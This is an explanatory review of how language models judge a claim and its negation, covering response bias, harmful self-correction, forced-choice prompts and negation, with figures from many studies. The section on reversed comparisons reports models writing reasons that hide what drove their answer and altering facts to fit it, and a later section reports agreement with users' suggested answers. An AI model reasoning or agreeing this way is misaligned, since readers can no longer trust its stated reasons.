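# How language models reverse correct answers when they reconsider contradictory claims, and what forced-choice prompts change

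## What it means to get both sides of a contradiction wrong

The simplest way to check a fact with a large language model is to give it a claim and ask whether it is true. But the model may call a claim true in one conversation and call its negation true in the next. It may also answer correctly and then abandon that answer when the user asks it to reconsider. Researchers have mostly studied these faults separately, the first as a problem of consistency and the second as a problem of self-correction. Both can occur when a model reconsiders its judgments of two contradictory claims, and a natural remedy is to make it choose one of the two.

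The claims "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" are a contradictory pair because exactly one of them is true. If a user presents each claim to the model in a separate conversation, and the model replies either "true" (accepting the claim) or "false" (rejecting it), there are four possible results.

| Result | "Canberra is the capital" (true) | "Canberra is not the capital" (false) | Right judgments |
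|---|---|---|---|
| Both judgments right | accepts | rejects | 2 |
| Both claims accepted | accepts | accepts | 1 |
| Both claims rejected | rejects | rejects | 1 |
| Full reversal | rejects | accepts | 0 |

When the model accepts both claims or rejects both, its answers are incoherent, and a reader can see the error without knowing the subject. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* that Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats this example. One possible cause of such answers is response bias, a tendency to give the same kind of reply whatever the question.

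When a model fully reverses its answers to a pair of contradictory claims, the two replies are consistent with each other but both wrong, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, use the term negational consistency for the requirement that a model's predictions be opposite for texts with opposite meanings. A model that fully reverses a pair meets that requirement. The same researchers note that the field has no agreed definition of consistency, and that a model can be consistent and factually wrong.

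Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this difference either. An incoherent pair always contains exactly one right judgment, so it scores half. A model that gets 75% of its single judgments right may have got half its pairs fully right and been incoherent on the other half, or it may have got three quarters of its pairs fully right and reversed the rest, without ever contradicting itself.

### Contradictories and contraries

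All this depends on the two claims being contradictories, which is the logicians' term for a claim and its plain negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the idea to two principles of Aristotle's. The law of non-contradiction allows at most one of the two claims to be true, so a model that accepts both violates it. The law of excluded middle requires at least one to be true, so a model that rejects both violates that law. Suber, in *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle*, shortens the two laws to "not both" and "not neither". Full reversal, in which the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, violates neither law, so it can't be detected by logic alone.

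Many pairs of claims that look like opposites are only contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "X is larger than Y" and "Y is larger than X" are contraries because X and Y may be the same size, in which case a model is right to reject both. A model is also right to reject both "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia", since the capital is Canberra. Subcontraries, such as "some Greeks are bald" and "some Greeks are not bald", can both be true, so a model can accept both without error.

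Models often write contraries. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) collected pairs of conflicting sentences that one model had produced about the same subject. In one pair, ChatGPT gave a computer scientist's birth year as 1955 and also as 1960. Such a conflict proves that at least one sentence is false, but not that the other is true. The researchers annotated both sentences as false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's conflicting pairs.

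Tests that use reversed comparisons therefore have to rule out ties. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as whether one place lies south of another, and then the same question with the places swapped. They kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two values, such as at least one degree for the position of cities or two years for release dates. They then had a language model check each remaining pair, and discarded it if answering "yes" to both questions or "no" to both would not be a contradiction. Each pair left after this filtering works like a claim and its negation.

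A question with an explicit negation, such as one that begins "Is it not probable that", can sound like an invitation to agree, so a "yes" may mean that the thing is probable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) deals with this by using matched openings, "Is it true that" and "Is it false that", which push the model less in either direction. Claims about the future raise a different problem, because some philosophers, following one reading of Aristotle, hold that neither "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" nor its negation is true yet. Questions about settled facts avoid this problem.

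### Two ways of asking again

Free reflection means asking a model to review its answer in open text, with no new evidence and no fixed list of answers. A typical prompt, from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." They call this intrinsic self-correction because the model relies only on its own abilities, without feedback from a person, search engine or answer key on whether its first answer was right.

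A forced choice makes the model pick one answer from a fixed list, with no way to decline. For the pair about Canberra, the prompt might be: "Which statement is true? (A) Canberra is the capital of Australia. (B) Canberra is not the capital of Australia. Reply with A or B only."

In a forced choice between contradictory claims A and B, picking A means accepting A and rejecting B. A correct pick therefore gets both judgments right, while a wrong pick accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is a full reversal. A reply that follows the format can't accept both claims or reject both, so only two of the four possible results remain. This is true of any model, including one that picks at random.

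A forced choice turns each pair that would have been incoherent into one that is either fully right or fully reversed. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs claim by claim, and 60 come out fully right, 24 incoherent and 16 fully reversed. If it then has to choose within each pair, and it settles the 24 incoherent ones roughly at random and keeps its view of the others, about 72 pairs come out right and 28 reversed. The share of right judgments stays at 72%, but the contradictions are gone and there are about 12 more full reversals. To do better, the model needs knowledge that separate questioning failed to bring out.

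A forced choice between contraries can make a model give a wrong answer, because both claims may be false. If X and Y are the same size and the only options are "X is larger" and "Y is larger", both are wrong.

The options in the list also matter. One prompt in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) ends with "Output only FINAL: YES or FINAL: NO", which forces a choice about a single claim. A model given this prompt once for a claim and once for its negation can still answer yes to both or no to both, so all four results remain possible. Only a forced choice *between* the two claims rules out incoherent answers. Zhang's prompt also tells the model to reconsider its earlier answer, so it combines reconsideration with a fixed answer format. An experiment can vary either one alone.

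### What a second look adds and removes

A second look can replace a wrong answer with a correct one, which is a corrective change, or a correct answer with a wrong one, which is a harmful change. Let *a* be the accuracy before the second look, *h* the share of initially correct answers that it spoils, and *c* the share of initially wrong answers that it fixes. Then:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

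The term *a*(1 − *h*) covers the correct answers that survive, and (1 − *a*)*c* covers the repaired errors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive the rule in this form in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), where they call 1 − *h* the confidence level and *c* the critique score. Zhang calls *h* the harm rate and *c* the recovery rate, and *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) calls them the harmful and beneficial revision rates.

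Suppose a model starts with 80 of 100 answers correct, then reconsiders them all, spoiling 15% of the correct answers and fixing 40% of the wrong ones. It loses 12 correct answers and gains 8. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76. Accuracy falls by four points because the model started with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones, even though it fixed wrong answers at well over twice the rate at which it spoiled correct ones.

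The break-even point follows from setting the losses equal to the gains, *ah* = (1 − *a*)*c*, which rearranges to:

*c*/*h* = *a*/(1 − *a*)

At *a* = 0.80 the ratio is 4, so with *h* at 0.15 the model would have to fix 60% of its errors to keep its accuracy unchanged. If *h* went above 0.25, even fixing every error would not be enough. The ratio rises with starting accuracy, from 1 at 50% to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so a more accurate model has to fix a larger share of its errors for the same *h*.

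Real figures show the same effect. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Zhang reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fixed 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 5.4% of its correct answers. The first rate is about 6.4 times the second, but with a starting accuracy of 89%, the model needed a ratio of about 8.4 to break even, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct fixed a smaller share of its errors, 20.7%, but gained 1.7 points because it spoiled only 1.4% of its correct answers.

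*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the rule to repeated rounds of reconsideration by treating *h* and *c* as constant. On that assumption, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *h*) whatever its starting value. In the worked example, it falls from 0.80 to 0.76, then to about 0.74, and levels off near 0.73. A model with the same two rates that started below 0.73 would rise to that level instead, so revision that lowers a strong model's accuracy can raise a weak one's.

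The rule treats each answer as a single item, but a contradictory pair judged claim by claim contains two. A fully right pair is fully reversed only if the model changes both judgments when it reconsiders. If each judgment had a 15% chance of being changed, independently of the other, only about 2% of fully right pairs would be fully reversed, while 25.5% would become incoherent. Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a model that reviews both judgments in one conversation may well change them together. If it always did, 15% of the pairs would be reversed and none would become incoherent. In a forced choice between the claims, choosing one rejects the other, so a single harmful change reverses the pair.

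### What experiments have tested

Several research groups, including Arcuschin and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues, have directly tested whether models answer opposite questions coherently when asked them separately. Others have measured how reconsideration affects single answers, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered 2023 models' accuracy on reasoning questions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) pooled results from five newer models and found gains on every benchmark they tried.

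No single study appears to have had models reconsider contradictory pairs both freely and by forced choice. How often free reflection reverses two correct judgments, and how much a forced choice would change that rate, can therefore only be inferred. This inference assumes that the harm rate for a lone question also applies when the model has answered the opposite question. It also requires an estimate of how often the two judgments change together, which single-question accuracy scores cannot provide. Comparisons of answer formats also need care. Stav and colleagues report multiple-choice and open-ended results separately, but the two sets contain different questions, so a gap between them may come from the questions rather than the format.

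## Giving the same answer to two opposite questions

A model can contradict itself before anyone asks it to reconsider, by answering "yes" to both of two opposite questions or "no" to both. The most detailed evidence comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who used reversed comparisons to study whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, shows how it reached its answer. When a model argues for "yes" on both questions, at least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something other than the written reasoning may have caused the answer.

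### The reversed comparisons

Each pair of questions compares two things on one property, such as area, population, latitude or release date. The answer to "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" is "no", and the answer to the reverse question is "yes". The researchers also wrote versions with "smaller" in place of "larger". After filtering, they had 4,834 pairs covering 29 properties. The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The researchers collected ten responses to each question, or 20 per pair.

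A pair had to meet three conditions to count as a contradiction. First, accuracy on its two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Because the right answers are opposite, a gap that large means at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same word. Second, the model's answers to all the questions of that type, such as every "larger area" question, had to differ from an even split of "yes" and "no" by at least five points. Third, the pair's answers had to favor the same word as the answers for the whole type.

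This rule picks out only strong and systematic leanings. It doesn't count full reversals, where a model gets both questions wrong every time, because the accuracy is the same on both questions. It also doesn't count a pair that leans towards "yes" when its type leans towards "no".

| Model | Pairs counted as contradictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.6% |
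| Qwen 32B | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | under 0.5% each |

In an earlier version of the paper, which used 7,400 less carefully filtered pairs, contradiction rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking fell from 16.3% in that version to 1.8% in the later one, so ambiguous questions had probably caused most of its apparent contradictions. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. Several models have contradiction rates below that, so ambiguity could explain all their contradictions, but it can't account for the rates of GPT-4o-mini and Claude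 3.5 Haiku. In a separate test, the researchers made "south of" and "east of" as clear as possible by comparing the latitudes of places with nearly the same longitude, and the longitudes of places with nearly the same latitude. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.1% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.7%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on none.

Extended thinking seems to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoid contradicting itself, but part of the gain comes from declining to answer. With a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, the model gave at least one "unknown" response on 27.1% of questions. With a budget of 64,000, it did so on 6.5% and contradicted itself slightly more often.

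### Whether the answer comes before the reasons

Arcuschin and colleagues call their explanation implicit post-hoc rationalization. They propose that the wording of a question biases the model towards "yes" or "no", and that the model then writes reasons for that answer without mentioning the bias.

The researchers' leading example compares the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered in 25 of 25 responses that *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 responses to the reversed question that *Puratchikkaaran* did. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it changed the date of *Puratchikkaaran* to fit its answer, giving 1990 in one response and 2013 in another. The model could not reliably date *Puratchikkaaran* even when the researchers asked for the year directly. Over five attempts with extended thinking on, it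 gave years from 1987 to 2013.

The example may also have a simpler explanation. A model that has to guess a date may guess a later one for whichever film the question describes as later, then base its answer on that guess rather than settle on an answer in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which different wordings lead the model to recall different facts. Among the eight models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, they found that the argument changed but the facts didn't in a median of 18% of those pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, usually denied that the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina is south of the Ajay River in India, often on the ground that places on different continents can't be compared in this way. When asked the reverse, it compared their latitudes without raising that problem. Different recall doesn't explain that change, but it could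 explain the median of 52% of pairs in which only the facts changed.

Other research makes it plausible that wording affects recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when the question ran in the usual direction (such as who someone's mother is) and 74% when it ran in reverse (whose mother someone is). The models did no worse on the reverse questions when they were given a list of possible answers, so they had stored the facts but failed to retrieve them. This finding supports the objection only by analogy, because answering a swapped comparison takes the same two facts in either order.

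Models might also contradict themselves because the prompt demands a "yes" or "no" when neither is clearly right. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues allowed five models to answer "N/A" in such cases. The contradiction rate fell from 7.4% to 4.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 13.5% to 12.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Random sampling is also a poor explanation, at least for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the amount of randomness. Training models to please people can't be the only cause either, since the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, which has had no such training, contradicted itself more often than Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

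The model may instead be answering a different question from the one it was asked. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but the models often checked whether X was true instead. For "believe" and three similar verbs, accuracy on false claims averaged 48.3%, and an instruction not to check the facts raised it to 80.7%. A model could also give the same answer to a claim and its negation if it judged the same underlying fact both times. But it would then answer "yes" twice for some claims and "no" twice for others, depending on the fact. A consistent lean toward one answer across a whole type of question looks more like response bias.

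The most direct test would be to look for the lean inside the model before it starts reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activations, on Llama 3.3 70B as it processed the prompt. The best probe explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model said "yes" to types of question that the probe had not seen. That suggests some of the lean is present early. But the researchers chose this probe from many, and in the earlier version of the paper a similar result grew much weaker when they repeated the training with four other random seeds. A probe also can't show that the signal it reads causes the answer. A better test, which the researchers propose, would be to alter that signal and see whether the answers change.

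### Sound reasoning and the wrong last word

Some contradictions don't fit post-hoc rationalization. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to say which of two Syrian villages, Deir Huwayt and Qabu Shamsiyah, lies south of the other. It answered correctly in 8 of 10 responses to one wording and 3 of 10 to the reverse. The two wordings have opposite correct answers, so the 8 correct responses to the first and the 7 wrong responses to the second all gave the same answer. That makes 15 of 20, which just meets the threshold. Of all possible pairs with one response to each wording, 24% are fully right, 14% are full reversals and 62% are incoherent.

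In all 7 wrong responses, the reasoning was correct until the final step. Arcuschin and colleagues print one of these responses, which puts Qabu Shamsiyah at 33.58° north and Deir Huwayt at 33.45°, concludes that Deir Huwayt is south of Qabu Shamsiyah, and ends with "NO". Their appendix gives this as a wrong answer to "Is Qabu Shamsiyah located south of Deir Huwayt?", but "no" is wrong only for the opposite question, so the appendix has probably swapped the labels. If so, the model said "no" wrongly 7 times and correctly 8 times.

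The model's coordinates are also wrong. Both villages lie at about 34.99° north, with Qabu Shamsiyah little more than a hundred metres farther north, so the pair is a poor test of geography. But the model still contradicts itself, whatever the map shows, because its final answer is inconsistent with the coordinates it gave.

Here the model's reasons support the opposite of its final answer, as if a bias towards "no" had affected only that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues call this answer flipping. It fits rationalization poorly, because a model that built reasons for an answer it had already chosen should produce reasons that support it. Answer flipping appeared in 93.7% of the contradictory pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 45.6% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 7.7% of those from DeepSeek R1. Changed facts, which fit rationalization better, appeared in 14.3%, 76.2%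 and 100% respectively, although DeepSeek R1 had very few contradictory pairs. A pair can show both faults.

### A lean towards "no"

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models trained on human writing to do the same. He tested GPT-4o and four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B) on nine tasks using legal texts. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each item came in five forms. The neutral form offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a clause. The other four required "yes" or "no". One asked whether the clause was valid, and the other three began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree".

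In English, all five models gave more negative answers to the plain yes/no question than to the neutral form, with increases of between 31% and 203%. GPT-4o, for example, chose the negative option, such as "Void", on 37% of the 3,394 English items in the neutral form, but answered "no" on 63% in the yes/no form. The models showed no common pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" in English, whether the word expresses agreement or disagreement.

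Braun's counts for the "disagree" questions don't support the last part of that conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid. But Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "Void". All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen "Valid", the matching answer.

A model without response bias says "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" on each item, so its "no" answers to the two questions should total 3,394, one per item. GPT-4o's total was slightly higher, at 3,453. The other four models had totals between 2,374 and 2,712, so they must have said "yes" to both questions on many items, at least 20% of them for Mistral and at least 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. In English, all five models rejected the suggested label more often in every yes/no form than in the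 neutral one, including "Do you disagree?", where rejecting the label meant answering "yes".

*RBCorr* (2026) also found a moderate lean towards the word "no" in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. The lean was usually smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", and that current reasoning models also have strong leans.

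Repeating a question doesn't reveal this kind of bias, because a biased model reliably gives the same answer again. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time. It also contradicted itself on opposite statements about personality, for example by agreeing with both, about 21% of the time, compared with about 8% for people.

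### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

A model may choose a "yes" printed first in a list of options because of the view it expresses, because it comes first, because of the word "yes" itself, or because it affirms what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) calls these factors stance, position, word and verdict, and varies them separately on 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule or sacrificing someone for the greater good, and keeping to the rule. The experiment made 1.35 million separate calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mostly in how much reasoning the models were set to do. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

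Huang measured the models' stances without yes/no questions by having them rate each course using many different wordings and numerical scales. The ratings agreed fairly well with one another.

For position and word, Huang asked "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" about the same course, sometimes printing "yes" first and sometimes "no". Let *d* be the share of "yes" answers to the approve question minus the share of "no" answers to the oppose question. A coherent model scores 0, one that always says "yes" scores 1 and one that always says "no" scores −1. If *d*₁ is the score with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the score with "no" printed first, then:

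word effect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2

position effect = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off had the largest bias, with a *d*₁ of −0.91. To score that low, it must have said "yes" to the approve question at most 9% of the time and "no" to the oppose question at least 91% of the time, so it nearly always rejected both. The score is the sum of a word effect of −0.70, towards "no", and a position effect of −0.21, towards the option printed last. Printing "no" first would have brought the score to about −0.49. These figures are based on incomplete data because Huang could not decode some of the model's responses.

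The words "yes" and "no" always express a verdict, so this design can't separate a preference for the word from a preference for the verdict. Huang replaced them with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which letter meant approval, which came first and whether the question was about approving or opposing. Any remaining preference for affirming the question is the verdict effect. In GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning it was +0.42, the largest of any configuration, even though the model's *d*₁ was only −0.08. A tendency to affirm the question and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled out in *d*₁. The verdict effect also appeared with every other set of labels Huang tried in the full design.

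Applied to a claim and its negation in separate prompts, the biases work as follows.

| Bias | Answers to the two questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the word "yes" | "yes" to each | accepts both |
| Towards the word "no" | "no" to each | rejects both |
| Towards the option printed last | the last word in the list, both times | accepts both if "yes" is last, rejects both if "no" is last |
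| Towards affirming the question | affirms each, even when the options are letters | accepts both |

A model that answers only from its stance on an issue gives opposite answers to the two questions. If the questions are factual, it gets both right or both wrong, depending on whether its stance is correct. Asking the model to choose between the two claims can cancel a bias towards "yes" or "no", because neither word is an option.

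These biases matter most when the model has no firm view. Huang describes the chance that a model endorses a course with the formula

*p* = σ((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)

where *θ* is its stance, from −1 to 1, *m* is the strength of the bias and *s* is how gradually its answer changes as its stance does. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The sign is plus when "yes" endorses the course and minus when "no" does. Suppose *m* is −0.3, a bias towards "no", and *s* is 0.2. A model with no preference (*θ* = 0) says "yes" to the approve question 18% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 82% of the time, so it usually rejects both. At *θ* = 0.9 the two figures are 95% and almost 100%, and the contradiction nearly disappears. If factual questions work in the same way, models should contradict themselves most where they know least, as Claude did with the film it couldn't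 date.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Huang's experiment measures whether a model's answers are coherent, not whether they are correct. Approving and opposing are not strict contradictories, because a person can do neither, so some double "no" answers may be sincere. But when Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of the responses clearly committed to one course of action, and the decisions closely followed the numerical ratings. This suggests that the models usually favored one course, which the yes/no answers had obscured.

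### Older and newer models

The newest models in the reversed-comparison experiment date from 2025, and smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did worst. Evidence on later models comes from questions about opinions and preferences.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on choices between two defensible options. One prompt asks "Is Luna the better choice?" for a cat's name, and another asks the same about Willow. GPT-3.5-Turbo said "yes" to 91% of these questions, so it must have accepted both options at least 82% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" to 24%, so it must have endorsed neither at least 52% of the time. The two claims are contraries, meaning they can't both be true but can both be false, as when the names are equally good. So only a double "yes" has to be a mistake. Parikh points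 out that a "no" may just be a refusal to choose.

When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree slightly more than with the neutral question, and newer ones agreed less. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so it was partly a tendency to say "yes". The newer models' lower agreement remained. DeepSeek's models showed no such difference between old and new, and in other families the newer models are also more capable, so the effect of age can't be isolated.

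Huang found no steady improvement with release date. Every configuration showed at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero, although with so many intervals a few would do so by chance. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at maximum reasoning, but it had word, position and label biases with thinking off. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna had larger verdict effects than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose bias came almost entirely from word and position. More reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's *d*₁ closer to zero by 0.70 and roughly halved Luna's verdict effect, from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the position effect but not the word effect.

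## Asking which answers are correct, then which are incorrect

A bias towards "yes" or "no" has no effect when a model picks its answers from a list that contains neither word. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, found that models contradict themselves on lists too. They gave a model a problem with several candidate answers and told it to output the correct ones. In a separate prompt, they gave it the same problem and answers and told it to output the incorrect ones. The model implicitly accepts any answer it leaves out of the second list as correct, so the first list should contain exactly those answers.

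Each option C gives two contradictory claims, "C is correct" and "C is incorrect". A model that puts C in both lists accepts both claims, and one that puts C in neither list rejects both.

### Scoring the two lists

One problem asks for the greatest integer *n* for which 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000. The options are A) 7, B) 8, C) 9, D) 10 and E) 11. The right answer is C, because 101 × 9² is 8,181 and 101 × 10² is 10,100. GPT-4 named C as correct, but when the prompt asked for the incorrect options, it named C, D and E. It therefore both accepted and rejected the right answer, and it put A and B in neither list. Only D and E break the inequality, so GPT-4 may have checked only that condition and overlooked the word "greatest", but this doesn't explain why it listed C as incorrect.

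Ahn and Yin score the disagreement by comparing *D*, the set of options that the model calls correct, with *L*, the set left over after removing those it calls incorrect:

score = 1 − F1(*D*, *L*), where F1 = 2|*D* ∩ *L*| / (|*D*| + |*L*|)

F1 is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. In the example, *D* contains only C and *L* contains A and B, so F1 is 0 and the score is 1, the worst possible. The published scores are multiplied by 100.

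The score is calculated without an answer key, so a model can do well on it while being wrong. If GPT-4 had called D correct and the other four options incorrect, it would have scored a perfect 0 with the wrong answer. Similarly, a model that fully reverses its answers on a pair of contradictory claims is still consistent.

The score also penalizes incomplete lists, so it doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself. Suppose GPT-4 had named C as correct and only D and E as incorrect. It would have put every option it named in the right list, but A, B and C would have been left over, giving an F1 of 2/(1 + 3) and a score of 50. Leaving options out is a milder mistake than calling the same option both correct and incorrect. Empty replies also raise the score. If a model names nothing in either reply, all the options are left over and it scores 100. Ahn and Yin found that the open models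 often ignored formatting instructions and sometimes stopped before giving a valid answer, so their scores may be higher partly because they failed to answer.

### Six models on three sets of problems

The experiment used 5,000 high-school problems from MATH, 2,985 college-level problems from MathQA and 1,049 items from EquInfer, where the task is to choose the equation that belongs at a given point in a scientific paper. Each MathQA problem has five options and each EquInfer item has four, with one correct. MATH has no options, so the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem repeatedly until it had produced five different answers, which may not include the correct one.

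| Model | MATH | MathQA | EquInfer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.8 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 61.2 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 71.8 | 68.7 | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 79.6 |

Suppose a model picks one option at random as correct, then independently leaves one random option out of its list of incorrect ones. With five options, the two picks match a fifth of the time, so the model would average 80, or 75 with four options. Llama 3 8B did about as badly as this random model, and on EquInfer only GPT-4 and Qwen did clearly better.

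The scores changed little when Ahn and Yin reworded the prompts, for example by asking for the "right" or "appropriate" options instead of the "correct" ones. Of the 36 results from reworded prompts, 31 were within four points of the original. The largest change was Mixtral's on MathQA, from 63.6 to 73.3. Over five repeated runs of the original prompts, the standard deviation of each score was at most 0.8 points.

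### Why a list of options was not enough

Both prompts showed the model every option, but neither limited how many it could name. GPT-4 named one option in its first reply and three in its second. Models may also tend to choose a particular number of options. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of select-all-that-apply questions, calls this count bias.

Fixing the number of correct answers would not have guaranteed consistency either. With two options, a model could answer "A" both when asked which one is correct and when asked which one is incorrect. A forced choice avoids this contradiction because the model gives only one reply.

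GPT-4's score on MATH tended to rise as the number of options increased from two to five. Some of that rise comes from the added options alone, since the score of the random model described above would go from 50 to 80 over the same range.

Agreement between the two lists is some evidence that an answer is correct, at least for stronger models. Ahn and Yin tried accepting an answer only if both prompts marked it as correct. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, this beat a majority vote over repeated attempts by 0.6 to 2.5 points on all three sets of problems. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than a point in either direction. Llama 3 did reasonably well with the direct prompt alone but much worse with the reverse prompt alone, which suggests that it handled the word "incorrect" poorly.

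### Whether negation is the cause

Ahn and Yin checked this explanation by running the same models on CondaQA, a reading test about negated statements. Models with higher inconsistency scores tended to make more errors on CondaQA, with a correlation of 0.67. But the comparison has only six data points, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. The correlation may also exist because weaker models do worse on both tests.

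A later paper, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), tests the effect of negation more directly. Models answered ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and separately answered the same questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. Almost any city except Madrid is a right answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The test used about 105,000 such pairs, built from six sets of questions covering facts, logic and images. When the eight models tested had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

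Some of these repeated answers may be a reasonable response to a strange question, since a model could treat the "not" as a mistake. The researchers removed questions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, but kept those that merely sounded unnatural.

The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. In Huang's experiment on moral dilemmas, by contrast, models contradicted themselves less when they held a firm view. These results are compatible because a firm view can outweigh a bias towards "yes" or "no" in a yes/no question. In an open question, the more confident a model is that Madrid is the capital, the more likely it is to answer "Madrid" despite the word "not".

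Yoon and colleagues traced how this happens, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer. These heads carry information from earlier words, such as "Spain", to the point where the model forms its reply. Other components keep the answer in the right category, such as cities, and promote a favored alternative, such as "Paris". The model doesn't seem to identify the original answer and then exclude it, so it can fail if the suppression is too weak or if the favored alternative happens to be the original answer.

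In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on selected neurons in cases where the model had repeated its answer, it still gave that answer in 58.6% of them. Weak suppression therefore explains part of these failures.

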